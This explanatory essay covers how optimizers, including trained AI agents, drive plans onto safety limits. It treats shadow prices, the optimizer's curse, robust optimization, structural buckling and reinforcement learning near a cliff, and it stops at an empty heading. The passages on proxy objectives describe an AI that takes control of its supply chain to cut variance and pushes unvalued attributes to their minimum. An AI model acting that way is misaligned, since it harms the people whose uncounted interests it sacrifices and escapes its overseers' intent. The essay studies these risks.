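A shadow price holds only over a certain range. The first 20 units of cooling margin cost 1 each. By then the plant has stopped making the second product, so any further margin reduces output of the first and costs 3 a unit. A cooling margin of 30 units therefore costs 50. In a problem like this one, an estimate based on the first unit alone will never be too high, but it may be far too low.

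When the problem is convex, meaning that returns are constant or diminishing and any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed, any plan that meets these conditions is a best plan. In a convex problem with curved limits, a best plan is sure to have such prices if at least one plan leaves room on every limit. This requirement is usually called Slater's condition (Boyd and Vandenberghe, *Convex Optimization*). The plant's limits are straight, so it doesn't need the condition, but the person's plan of (50, 40) would satisfy it.

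### Solving without the safety limit

Another test, which requires no calculus, is to remove the safety limit from the problem and solve it again. If the problem is convex and every best plan found this way breaks the limit, then the best plan with the limit in place lies exactly on it.

To see why, suppose the best plan with the limit in place, P, leaves some margin. A best plan without the limit, Q, must be worth more than P. A small step from P towards Q gives a mix of the two plans, which still meets the other limits and, with constant or diminishing returns, is worth more than P. If the step is small enough to stay within P's margin, the new plan also meets the safety limit, so P can't have been the best plan with that limit in place.

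In the plant, removing the cooling limit changes the best plan to (0, 160), which is worth 320 and needs 160 units of cooling. Removing the power limit instead changes it to (100, 0), which is worth 300 and needs 200 units of power. Each plan breaks the limit that was removed, so the original optimum lies on both limits. The incentive to ignore a limit is the value gained by doing so, which is 60 for cooling and 40 for power.

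It's best to remove one limit at a time, since removing several at once can only show that the best plan uses at least one of them fully. If every best plan without the limit breaks it, or if there is no best plan because the value can grow forever, then the best plan with the limit in place uses it fully. If some best plan stays within the removed limit, that plan is also best with the limit in place, so the limit doesn't lower the best achievable value.

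The test can fail when the problem is not convex. Suppose a furnace's yield has one peak at 700 degrees and a higher one at 950, with a dip between them, and the safety limit is 900. The best setting is 950 without the limit but may be 700 with it, which leaves a margin of 200 degrees. An optimizer that improves its plan in small steps could still end up on the limit if it started at 890, because the yield rises from there to 900. Such dips are common in real plants, for example where a machine must be off or running above some minimum load.

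### When the best plan keeps a margin

A best plan can stay inside a limit because the objective includes safety, but this depends on how much weight safety gets. Suppose the plant's owner adds a bonus for each unit of unused cooling. At 0.9 a unit, the best plan is still (60, 40), which uses all the cooling. At 1.1 it is (80, 0), which leaves 20 units unused. The switch comes at exactly 1, the shadow price of cooling, and any smaller bonus leaves the plan unchanged. A charge that grows without bound as the plan nears the limit would always keep the best plan some distance from it.

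Diminishing returns can also stop an optimizer before it reaches a safety limit. Suppose a plant earns 20q − 0.1q² from making q units of a single product, and the safety limit is 120 units. The hundredth unit adds almost nothing, so the best plan is 100, with a margin of 20. If the 20 in the formula rises to 22 because the product sells for more, the best plan is 110. At 24 the best plan is 120, so a 20 percent rise in the price removes a margin that nobody chose for safety.

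Finally, another limit may bind before the safety limit does. If the two-product plant had only 90 units of power, its best plan would be (0, 90), which leaves 10 units of cooling unused. Raising the power supply to 100 moves the best plan to (0, 100) and uses up that margin, with no change to the cooling system. A safety review of the power upgrade would catch this only if it included the cooling.

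### Small price changes and large jumps

The corner theorem also explains why an optimizer's plan can change abruptly. Keep the first product's value at 3 and let the second's vary:

| Value of a unit of y | Best plan | Unused cooling | Unused power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | (0, 100) | 0 | 60 |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | (60, 40) | 0 | 0 |
| Below 1.5 | (80, 0) | 20 | 0 |

When a unit of the second product is worth exactly 1.5, (60, 40) and (80, 0) are both worth 240, and so is every plan on the edge between them. If the unit value falls to 1.49, the optimizer's plan drops the second product and makes 20 more units of the first. This frees some cooling, but the reverse jump is dangerous. When the unit value rises from 1.49 to 1.51, all 20 units of cooling margin disappear, while the best plan's total value rises only from 240 to 240.4, so a supervisor who watches earnings would see almost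 no change.

A satisficer reacts differently to the same prices. Someone at (50, 40) who is content with a total value of 200 can stay there until the second product's value falls below 1.25. The person then has to search again and may also make a large jump.

Changing a limit usually moves the best plan less than changing a price does. One more unit of cooling moved the plan only from (60, 40) to (59, 42). A small change in a limit can move the corner a long way only when the two limits that meet there are nearly parallel.

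The jump between corners depends on constant returns. Suppose the first product earns 4.4x − 0.01x² instead of 3x, so each additional unit adds a little less than the one before. As the second product's value falls, the best plan now moves gradually along the power limit, from (60, 40) at 1.6 to (70, 20) at 1.5 and (80, 0) at 1.4. In general, if the objective is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different plans is always worth more than the average of their values, a bounded convex problem has a single best plan, which moves continuously with prices.

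A continuous change can still be fast. If the first product's returns diminished a tenth as quickly, a change of only 0.02 in the second product's value would shift the plan the whole way. Smoothing also doesn't restore the missing margin, because every plan along the way uses the full 160 units of power.

### Full power, then full brakes

Similar jumps occur when an optimizer controls a machine from moment to moment. Suppose a crane trolley must travel 100 metres and stop, and can speed up or brake at no more than 1 m/s². The fastest way is to accelerate as hard as possible for 10 seconds and then brake equally hard for another 10. Engineers call this bang-bang control because the control switches directly from one extreme to the other.

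An operator who used only 80 percent of the available acceleration and braking would take 22.4 seconds. The fastest plan saves 2.4 seconds a trip but leaves no braking in reserve, so the trolley will overshoot if the brakes are weaker than expected.

The general rule comes from the maximum principle, which the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956. At each moment, the best control setting u maximizes a quantity called the Hamiltonian, which combines the immediate gain with the value of where the setting takes the system. In problems like the trolley's, the Hamiltonian is a + σu, so the best setting is the highest one allowed while σ is positive and the lowest while σ is negative. When σ changes sign, the control jumps, just as the plant's plan jumps when a price crosses 1.5. If σ stays at zero for a while, this rule doesn't determine the setting, and the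 best one may lie in between.

Strict concavity smooths this jump too. If the trolley's designers penalize the square of the acceleration heavily enough to keep the trolley from reaching its limits, the best acceleration falls steadily over the trip and gradually turns into braking.

Abrupt switching alone is poor evidence of an optimizer. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating fully on or off because this design is simple to build.

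### Quantities the objective leaves out

So far we have assumed that the engineers wrote down every limit. If they forget the cooling limit, the optimizer picks (0, 160), which needs 160 units of cooling from a plant that can supply 100. A person who forgets the same limit and wants a value of 230 might still stop at (50, 40), which happens to be safe.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He considered a system with n variables whose objective depends on only k of them. The system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. This doesn't always happen, because pushing a variable to an extreme doesn't always help the objective.

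A system given a moderate target instead of a maximum may still push some other quantity to an extreme. Stuart Armstrong's *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should make 15 widgets and is penalized by the square of any deviation. Its expected loss is the variance of the output plus the squared distance of the average from 15. Once the average is right, the AI can still reduce its loss by making the variance extremely small, for instance by building excess capacity or taking control of its supply chain.

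Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's concern as a theorem. In their model, people care about a set of attributes of the world and want more of each. A robot maximizes a proxy, an objective that rises with some of these attributes and does not depend on the rest. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. If the robot's optimization converges to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest value, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that is in the proxy.

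Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can fall to zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality, a total of 14.1. In the simulation, the total rises at first and then falls, so early results would have looked encouraging.

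A safety margin can be one of the missing attributes. If the problem includes a hard limit, the lowest possible margin is zero, so by the theorem the final plan lies on the limit. Without a stated limit, the margin can fall far below zero, as it does at (0, 160).

The theorem assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. This assumption fails in the plant when the second product is worth less than 1.5. The objective doesn't include cooling margin, yet the best plan, (80, 0), leaves 20 units of it, because more cooling is useless without more power. Before applying the theorem to a real margin, an analyst should check that the optimizer could turn the margin into output. In convex problems, the analyst can check this by solving without the limit.

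Reaching the lowest value may not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when the overall loss is certain. They proved that optimizing the proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. A missing attribute must be able to fall low enough, and, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, compactness means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

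In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak to show that the proxy does harm. In his example, the amounts of two goods, x and y, can't be negative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. Maximizing x alone leads to about (4.25, 0), with a utility of about 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but better than a starting point of (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases. The condition is also too strong, since it rules out any utility function with a worst possible level, although proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

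Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If optimization then settles at a best state for the proxy, it leaves people worse off than before. For example, a plant crew at (50, 40) could gain at most 30 in output. If running with no cooling margin would add more than 30 to expected losses from accidents, the condition holds and maximizing output does harm. If it would add less, the crew may have been too cautious. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run and give no rate, so they can't show that an AI loses its margin faster than people do.

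Including every attribute in the objective doesn't solve the problem if the weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that rise with everything people value but trade the attributes off differently. They call a state optimizing if no attribute can increase without another falling. If people rate one of these states very low, maximizing some such proxy will lead there. In their example, a restaurant agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely. The plant's bonus of 0.9 was a mild case, since the objective counted spare cooling and the best plan left none. Cross and colleagues proved that bad proxies exist but didn't estimate how often training would produce one.

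The optimizer's strength also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. With much less information, a suitable proxy can still improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, the effect of stronger optimization depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so not every proxy becomes harmful.

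Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for ways to make a proxy safe. One is to hold every attribute missing from the proxy at its current value. This guarantees that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but it requires knowing which attributes are missing. Another is for people to revise the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This works only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly between revisions, because each proxy is reliable only near the state for which people chose it. A planner that can jump from one corner to another between revisions would change the world too quickly for this method to work.

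## Working out what happens when a limit is misjudged

A plan that goes right up to a safety limit is safe as long as the limit and every other number the planner used are exact. Most of those numbers are estimates, so it matters how often such a plan exceeds its limits and by how much.

### Errors in the two limits

In the two-product plant, the optimizer's plan of (60, 40) uses all of the estimated 100 units of cooling and 160 of power, while the person's plan of (50, 40) leaves margins of 10 units of cooling and 20 of power. Suppose the errors in the two estimates are independent and each true limit is normally distributed around its estimate, with a standard deviation of 4 units for cooling and 8 for power. Each true limit then falls within one standard deviation of its estimate about two times in three.

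The optimizer's plan breaks the cooling limit whenever the estimate was too high, which happens half the time. The same is true of the power limit. The plan stays within both limits only a quarter of the time, so it has a 75 percent chance of breaking at least one. The person's plan has a margin of 2.5 standard deviations on each limit. A true limit is at least that far below its estimate about 0.6 percent of the time, so the person's plan has about a 1.2 percent chance of breaking at least one.

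The crew that drifts from (50, 40) to (60, 40) over ten weeks passes through everything in between:

| Week | Plan | Cooling margin | Power margin | Chance of breaking at least one limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (50, 40) | 10 | 20 | 1.2% |
| 2 | (52, 40) | 8 | 16 | 4.5% |
| 4 | (54, 40) | 6 | 12 | 13% |
| 6 | (56, 40) | 4 | 8 | 29% |
| 8 | (58, 40) | 2 | 4 | 52% |
| 10 | (60, 40) | 0 | 0 | 75% |

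Each additional two weeks adds 6 to the plan's value. The first two weeks add about 3 percentage points of risk and the last two add 23, so if a planner goes all the way to the corner, most of the risk comes from the last few weeks added.

These percentages describe the engineers' uncertainty about a fixed limit, not how often accidents happen. If the plant can really cool 97 units, (60, 40) is 3 units over every day, and if it can cool 103, the plan is never over. The crew's cooling use rises by only one unit a week, so the first time it breaks the cooling limit, it is over by at most one unit and can step back if somebody notices. An optimizer that goes straight to (60, 40) is over by 3.2 units on average when it breaks the cooling limit, and by 6.4 when it breaks the power limit.

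The chance of a breach also depends on how many limits the plan uses up. A plan that used up ten limits with independent errors would break at least one 99.9 percent of the time. Shared errors make a breach less likely, because the limits then tend to hold or fail together. If one faulty instrument had distorted both of the plant's limits in the same direction and proportion, the optimizer's chance of breaking at least one would be 50 percent instead of 75.

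### The optimizer's curse

So far the errors have been in the limits, which are the same for every plan. Planners also have to estimate how much each plan will use, and those errors differ from plan to plan. An optimizer can then exceed a limit more than half the time, because the plans that look best tend to be the ones whose use was underestimated.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

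The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrected an error in that paper's simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07. The curse is therefore strongest when the options are nearly equal, as they are when a planner compares many small variations on one plan.

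Suppose ten plans have the same output and each needs 100 units of cooling, which is also the true limit. The planner has only an estimate for each plan, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 4 units. On average, the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The plan with the lowest estimate will therefore appear to need about 94 units, about 6 fewer than it really needs.

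An optimizer will use the 6 units that appear spare for more production, and the plant will then need about 106. This plan stays within the limit only if all ten estimates were too high, a 1 in 1,024 chance. With only one plan to consider, the same procedure would have broken the limit half the time. Searching more plans slowly widens the gap between estimated and actual use. With 100 plans, the one with the lowest estimate uses 10 units more than estimated, and with 1,000 plans it uses 13 more.

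The calculation assumes that each plan's error is independent of the others. If all ten estimates came from one badly calibrated meter, they would be wrong by the same amount, and choosing among them would not increase the error.

Satisficers also make this error. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the same overvaluation in any choice made because an uncertain estimate passes a threshold. A satisficer who takes the ten plans in order and accepts the first that appears to need no more than 100 units will underestimate its use by 3.2 units on average. If the satisficer insists on 96 or less, the average error for an accepted plan is 6.1 units, about the same as for the best-looking of ten. So a demanding standard has the same effect as a wide search, and the person's advantage comes from having modest standards.

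A fair test of an AI planner must compare plans with equal safety margins, but margins that are equal on paper may differ in operation. If two plans both show 10 units of spare cooling, but one was chosen as the best of a thousand candidates, that one probably has less than the other. The tester should compare margins measured in operation, or at least estimated again after the plans are chosen.

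Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each estimate before choosing, with Bayesian methods. If the plans' true needs vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have an error of σ, the corrected figure is

μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − μ).

With an average of 100 and both standard deviations equal to 4, the fraction is one half, so an estimate of 90 units is corrected to 95. If all the plans really need the same amount, τ is zero and every estimate moves to 100, which is the right answer for the ten plans above. The correction works because it allows for very low estimates usually being partly luck. It requires a good estimate of how much the plans really differ, and it doesn't add a safety margin, so a plan with a corrected estimate of exactly 100 will still need more than 100 about half the time.

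### An antenna, a truss and 90 linear programs

Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, at the Technion in Israel, tested how much small data errors harm the solutions that optimization software produces. They compared the nominal solution, which is best when all the estimated data are exact, with a robust solution, which is the best of those that stay within the limits for every data error in a stated range.

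The most extreme case in *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) is an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring. The antenna's response must stay between 0.9 and 1 within 13 degrees of straight up, and the objective is to minimize the sidelobe level, which is the antenna's largest response at elevations below 70 degrees. The nominal design achieves a sidelobe level of 0.018, which would be excellent.

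No amplifier can be set exactly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed the response 100 times, each time changing every ring's amplification at random by up to 0.1 percent. The sidelobe level was always at least 97, so the unwanted signal was about a hundred times as strong as the wanted one was supposed to be.

| Sidelobe level | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal design | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
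| Robust, for random errors | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, for the worst case | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The nominal design failed because it relies on large contributions from the rings cancelling almost perfectly. Errors of at most 0.1 percent can produce a response of 536, so the absolute values of those contributions must sum to more than 500,000. The optimization did not rule out such a design because the model treats the cancellation as exact and does not penalize it.

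Both robust designs use the same 40 rings. The worst-case version assumes that every amplifier could be off in the most harmful direction at once. The other treats the errors as random and ignores very unlikely combinations, which gives a lower sidelobe level. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed both for errors of 0.1 percent, yet their performance hardly changed at 2 percent. On paper, their sidelobe levels are three and a half to six times higher than the nominal design's, but the nominal design could never have achieved its calculated level.

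The truss is a frame of thin bars, fixed at one side and designed to be as stiff as possible for its weight under one given load. Its compliance, a measure of how much it gives way, is 1.000 under that load. Under a different load only 1 percent as large, the compliance is 17. Since compliance grows with the square of the force, a load of that size in the intended direction would have given a compliance of 0.0001. The optimizer put all the material where the stated load needed it and left almost nothing to resist a light push from elsewhere.

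Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required the robust truss to be stiff under the intended load and under any load up to a tenth as large at its joints. Compliance under the intended load rose from 1.000 to 1.002, while the worst compliance over the whole set of loads fell from more than 3,360 to 1.003.

To find out how common such failures are, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski took 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs that researchers use to test software. They first reported the study in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000). They assumed that simple coefficients, such as 1 or 3/4, were exact, as were all coefficients in equations. The other coefficients, such as 8.598819, looked like measurements of some process, which nobody would know to seven digits, so they treated these as uncertain. They solved each problem with commercial software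 and then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by 0.01 percent. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution then broke at least one limit by more than 50 percent of the limit's value.

One of the 13 was PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a sum to be at least 23.387. With errors of 0.01 percent in the worst directions, the sum falls short by about 105, or 450 percent of the required minimum. As with the antenna, this means terms with a combined size of about a million cancel to leave 23.

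Anyone with a written plan can check each limit for this weakness by multiplying each coefficient by its planned quantity, adding the absolute values of the results, and dividing by the limit. If the plan uses the limit fully, this ratio times the possible relative error in the coefficients gives the largest overshoot as a share of the limit. The ratio is about 45,000 for PILOT4's constraint. It is 1 for the plant's cooling limit at (60, 40), because 60 and 40 add up to the limit of 100, so errors of 0.01 percent in the cooling each product needs could cause an overshoot of at most 0.01 units.

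Making the linear programs' solutions robust to errors of 0.1 percent, ten times those in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called this surprising, but it makes sense if a problem has many solutions of nearly equal value and the solver returned a fragile one that was only slightly better. The 1 percent figure applies only to small errors. In the two-product plant, a plan that stays safe even if both limits are 5 percent lower than stated is worth 247 instead of 260, a loss of 5 percent.

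### Several ways of failing at the same load

In all these examples, breaking one limit leaves the others unchanged. In some structures, though, getting close to one limit lowers another, and the structure can collapse suddenly at a load well below the one the designer calculated. In *Dangers of Structural Optimization* (1974), the engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt argued that optimization tends to make several kinds of failure occur at the same load, and that small imperfections can then cause this kind of collapse.

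A thin-walled column under compression can buckle in two main ways: the whole column can bow sideways (overall buckling), or its walls can wrinkle (local buckling). A designer with a fixed weight of metal can spread it into a wide, thin-walled section that resists bowing, or keep it in a compact, thick-walled one that resists wrinkling. If the column would bow long before it wrinkled, the thickness of its walls is partly wasted, and moving some metal outward makes the column stronger. An optimizer keeps making such trades until the two buckling loads are equal, which puts the design at a corner where two limits meet.

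Bushnell's *Buckling of Shells* (1981), a survey for designers, traces the research on such columns. Koiter and Skaloud suggested in 1962 that setting the two loads equal could make a column severely sensitive to imperfections. Van der Neut later confirmed this for a column with two flat load-bearing flanges. A long flange that has wrinkled keeps only about 41 percent of its stiffness against further compression, and the column's resistance to bowing depends on that stiffness. A column that was only just stiff enough to stay straight therefore collapses when its flanges wrinkle. Real flanges are never perfectly flat, so they lose stiffness before they reach the calculated load, and the column bows early.

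The arithmetic of imperfections is unforgiving too. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, worked through a simple column that starts out slightly tilted. For a small tilt θ₀, the largest load it can carry is approximately

λ_max = λ_bif(1 − Sθ₀^(2/3)),

where λ_bif is the buckling load of the perfect column and S measures its sensitivity. The power of two-thirds, which Koiter had found for a whole class of structures, means that a tilt one-eighth as large still causes a quarter of the loss. More careful manufacture therefore helps less than a builder might hope. In the plant, by contrast, dividing the error in a limit by eight divides the overshoot by eight.

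Bushnell describes experiments by Thompson, Tulk and Walker that support the theory. They made stiffened panels (thin sheets with ribs on one side) from epoxy plastic. They heated, loaded and cooled the plastic to freeze in waves of a chosen size, and applied the load off-centre to imitate a bent panel. The panels' strength was most sensitive to both imperfections when the calculated local and overall buckling loads were equal.

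Butler, Lillico and colleagues crushed five aluminium panels designed by optimization software (*Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, 2001). The software used a linear theory of buckling, which doesn't model what happens after buckling starts. The buckling modes interacted significantly in every final failure. Butler and colleagues drew particular attention to one "violently unstable and unpredictable" form, which combined overall buckling with buckling of the ribs. It could occur even when the first wrinkles in the skin had pushed the panel the opposite way.

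More recent computer models show the same pattern in trusses. In *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025), designs calculated to meet a required buckling load failed below their predicted load once a small sideways force acted on them. The percentage shortfall grew with the required load. When the optimization also accounted for the structure's behavior just after buckling, it produced stable designs that were less sensitive to imperfections.

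An optimized design can also be weaker than intended even without imperfections. Bushnell described a ring-stiffened cylinder that a program had designed to be as light as possible while withstanding an external pressure of 12.55 megapascals. The program used a simple formula for each kind of buckling, and its best design was exactly at the limit for four of them. A more accurate analysis of the same perfect cylinder predicted buckling at 11.35 megapascals, about 10 percent lower. One cylinder can't show whether the search favoured designs whose strength the formulas overestimated, but the optimizer's curse is a reason to expect it.

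Some of the evidence is less alarming. Crawford and Hedgepeth, whose work Bushnell also reviewed, calculated the best designs for lattice columns and sandwich panels with slightly wavy parts. Both structures were sensitive to imperfections, but making the two buckling loads equal gave a design nearly as good as the best one for an imperfect structure. Designers would still need to set the working load below the calculated one. In *Discrete Stiffness Tailoring* (2021), Culliford, Scarth and colleagues built a minimum-weight composite wing panel 14.4 percent lighter than the best design of uniform stiffness. It reached a buckling load within 5 percent of the prediction without failing. This was only one panel, but it shows that a light, optimized structure can perform as calculated.

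Allowing for the imperfection during design also helps. In *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, Lillico, Butler and colleagues used software to design a panel, assuming it would be bent by one five-hundredth of its length and allowing the skin to wrinkle at 60 percent of the design load. The four panels they built failed at 71.6 to 77 kilonewtons, above the design load of 69 kilonewtons. The skin began to wrinkle at 37 to 46 kilonewtons, so the strain gauges gave plenty of warning before the collapse.

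### When running at the limit does little harm

In 77 of the 90 linear programs, no limit was broken by more than half its value, so the result does not show that optimized plans usually fail badly. NETLIB is also a collection of test problems, not a random sample of industrial plans, so 13 in 90 is not the failure rate of plans in use. But a chemical reactor 20 percent over its pressure limit would count among the 77. The errors were only about one part in ten thousand, and few plants know their cooling capacity that precisely.

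The plant's 75 percent and NETLIB's 13 in 90 are therefore compatible, because the plant's figure counts every breach and NETLIB's counts only very large ones. A plan set at the limit will often slightly exceed it. Whether that matters depends on the size of the overshoot, its consequences, and whether anyone can undo it.

More accurate data would make the overshoot smaller. If engineers measured the plant's cooling limit ten times as precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.4 units, (60, 40) would still break that limit half the time because it has no margin, but it would go over by only 0.3 units on average when it did. Giving up one unit of cooling would then reduce the chance of a breach to 0.6 percent, so a small margin would protect the plant as well as a large one did before.

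A limit is soft if going slightly over it does only slight harm. Suppose the power limit is a contract with the electricity supplier, who charges 2 for each unit above it. The optimizer's plan exceeds the true limit by 3.2 units on average, including the times when it stays within the limit, so the plant pays an average of 6.4. Leaving 20 units of power unused would cost 20 in lost output. Running at the limit is therefore the better choice here, even though the plant breaks the contract half the time, but it would not be if the extra power melted a cable.

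Some breaches are recoverable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the example of a company that extracts an active ingredient from raw material to make a drug, in *Robust Linear Optimization*, a chapter in a software manual. The best plan uses every gram of the ingredient and promises a profit of $8,820. The raw material's strength varies by 2 percent either way, so half the time there is too little of the ingredient and the company makes 2 percent less of the drug. Nobody is hurt, but profit then falls by 21 percent because most costs stay the same.

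The robust plan buys none of the original raw material and switches to a slightly more expensive one whose strength varies by only 0.5 percent. It guarantees a profit of $8,295, while the original plan averages $7,843 after its adjustments. So the margin increased average profit even though a breach was harmless. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add that most problems have no obvious small adjustment that would bring a plan back within its limits, and that sometimes the whole plan has to change, as it did here.

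It can be hard to know in advance whether a breach will be recoverable. Lillico and colleagues tested four aluminium panels of the same design, which failed at similar loads. After failing, one could still carry 86 percent of its failure load, and another only 32 percent.

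## Predicting where a trained agent will settle and how fast

Given the two-product plant's objective and limits, planning software finds the corner plan of (60, 40), which lies on the safety limit, in one calculation and without trying anything in the plant. An agent that learns by trial passes through thousands of other ways of running the plant before it reaches that plan, if it ever does. An engineer can still check whether the best solution lies on the safety limit by solving the problem without that limit, but predicting where the agent will end up also requires knowing how it learns and when the learning stops.

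### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions. Its objective is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent tries actions and shifts its policy toward those that earned more reward. It has to explore to find better actions, often by trying some at random. Developers use this method for robots, game-playing programs and language models.

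### A path along a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has an example in which two learning methods settle at different distances from the same hazard. In the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Gym's *Cliff Walking*, a software version of the task, has 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is the bottom-left corner, the goal is the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step, but a step onto the cliff loses it 100 and sends it back to the start. The shortest path takes 13 steps, going up one square, right 11 and down one, and passes directly above all ten cliff squares.

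The two methods are Q-learning and Sarsa (named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action). Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Both usually take the action with the highest estimate, but one time in ten they pick a direction at random. After a move from s to a new state s′ with reward r, they shift Q(s, a) part of the way toward a target:

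- Q-learning: r plus the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′
- Sarsa: r plus Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Q-learning therefore values a square on the edge as if every later move would be the best one. Sarsa's estimates also reflect the times when the next move was random and the agent fell. Q-learning learned the 13-step path along the edge, and Sarsa learned a longer, safer path through the upper part of the grid. While the random moves continued, the Q-learning agent occasionally fell and earned less per episode than the Sarsa agent.

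On each of the ten squares above the cliff, the agent makes a random move 10 percent of the time, and a quarter of those moves go down, so it has a 2.5 percent chance of falling. The chance of at least one fall per trip is therefore 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. Walking one row higher adds two steps, and the agent would have to make at least two random moves down to fall from there. The extra steps lose two points, far less than the expected loss from a 22 percent chance of losing 100.

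If the developers gradually reduce the random moves, the detour still loses two points, but the risk it avoids shrinks. Once fewer than about 1 move in 130 is random, the edge is the better path even for an agent that allows for its own mistakes. With no random moves, the agent's next action is always the one with the highest estimate, so the two methods have the same target. Sutton and Barto note that both would then converge on the edge path.

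David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook shows a similar switch in another small problem. In *On-Policy Learning*, when 20 percent of moves are random, Sarsa's best move from one square is to go right, at an estimated 9.27 against 7.90 for going up. When 10 percent are random, going up is better, at 13.95 against 13.04, because the dangerous square on that route is less of a risk.

Sarsa's margin allows for the agent's own random moves. If the developers stop the learning and the random moves at the same time, the agent keeps the safe path it has learned, but if it goes on learning while the random moves die away, its path shifts to the edge of the cliff. Randomness in the environment has a more lasting effect. If a strong enough wind often pushed the agent sideways, the best path itself would stay away from the cliff, and more training wouldn't remove that margin.

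Q-learning's approach to the cliff edge also looks like drift in a human crew. Van Seijen and colleagues (2009), whose results Sutton and Barto reproduce, suggested that Q-learning first finds paths that detour away from the cliff, then improves them until they run close to it. The later paths were better for an agent that makes no mistakes, but this agent was still making random moves, so its results got worse.

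### A budget for unsafe behaviour

In cliff walking, a fall has a price, but no rule forbids it. To give an agent a limit instead, researchers use a constrained Markov decision process, which adds two things to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. One is a cost c, a second number that the agent receives after each action and that measures unsafe behaviour. The other is the cost budget d, a ceiling on the agent's average total cost. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

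maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] and J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ]. The E stands for the average over many episodes, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent's margin is d − J_c(π), the unspent part of the budget.

Many experiments use Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019, or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe the layout in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. A robot has 1,000 steps to reach goals on an open floor, and a new goal appears each time it reaches one. Hazards often lie in the way, and touching one adds to the cost without necessarily slowing the robot down. An agent can therefore often earn more reward by accepting more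 cost.

This way of posing the problem doesn't reward the agent for leaving a margin. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that safety requirements typically saturate: once the agent meets the threshold, lowering the cost further doesn't make it any safer. Ignoring margins is reasonable if whoever set the budget already allowed for error. If the budget is only a best guess at what the plant can tolerate, an agent with this objective still has no reason to stay below it.

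### When the best policy spends the whole budget

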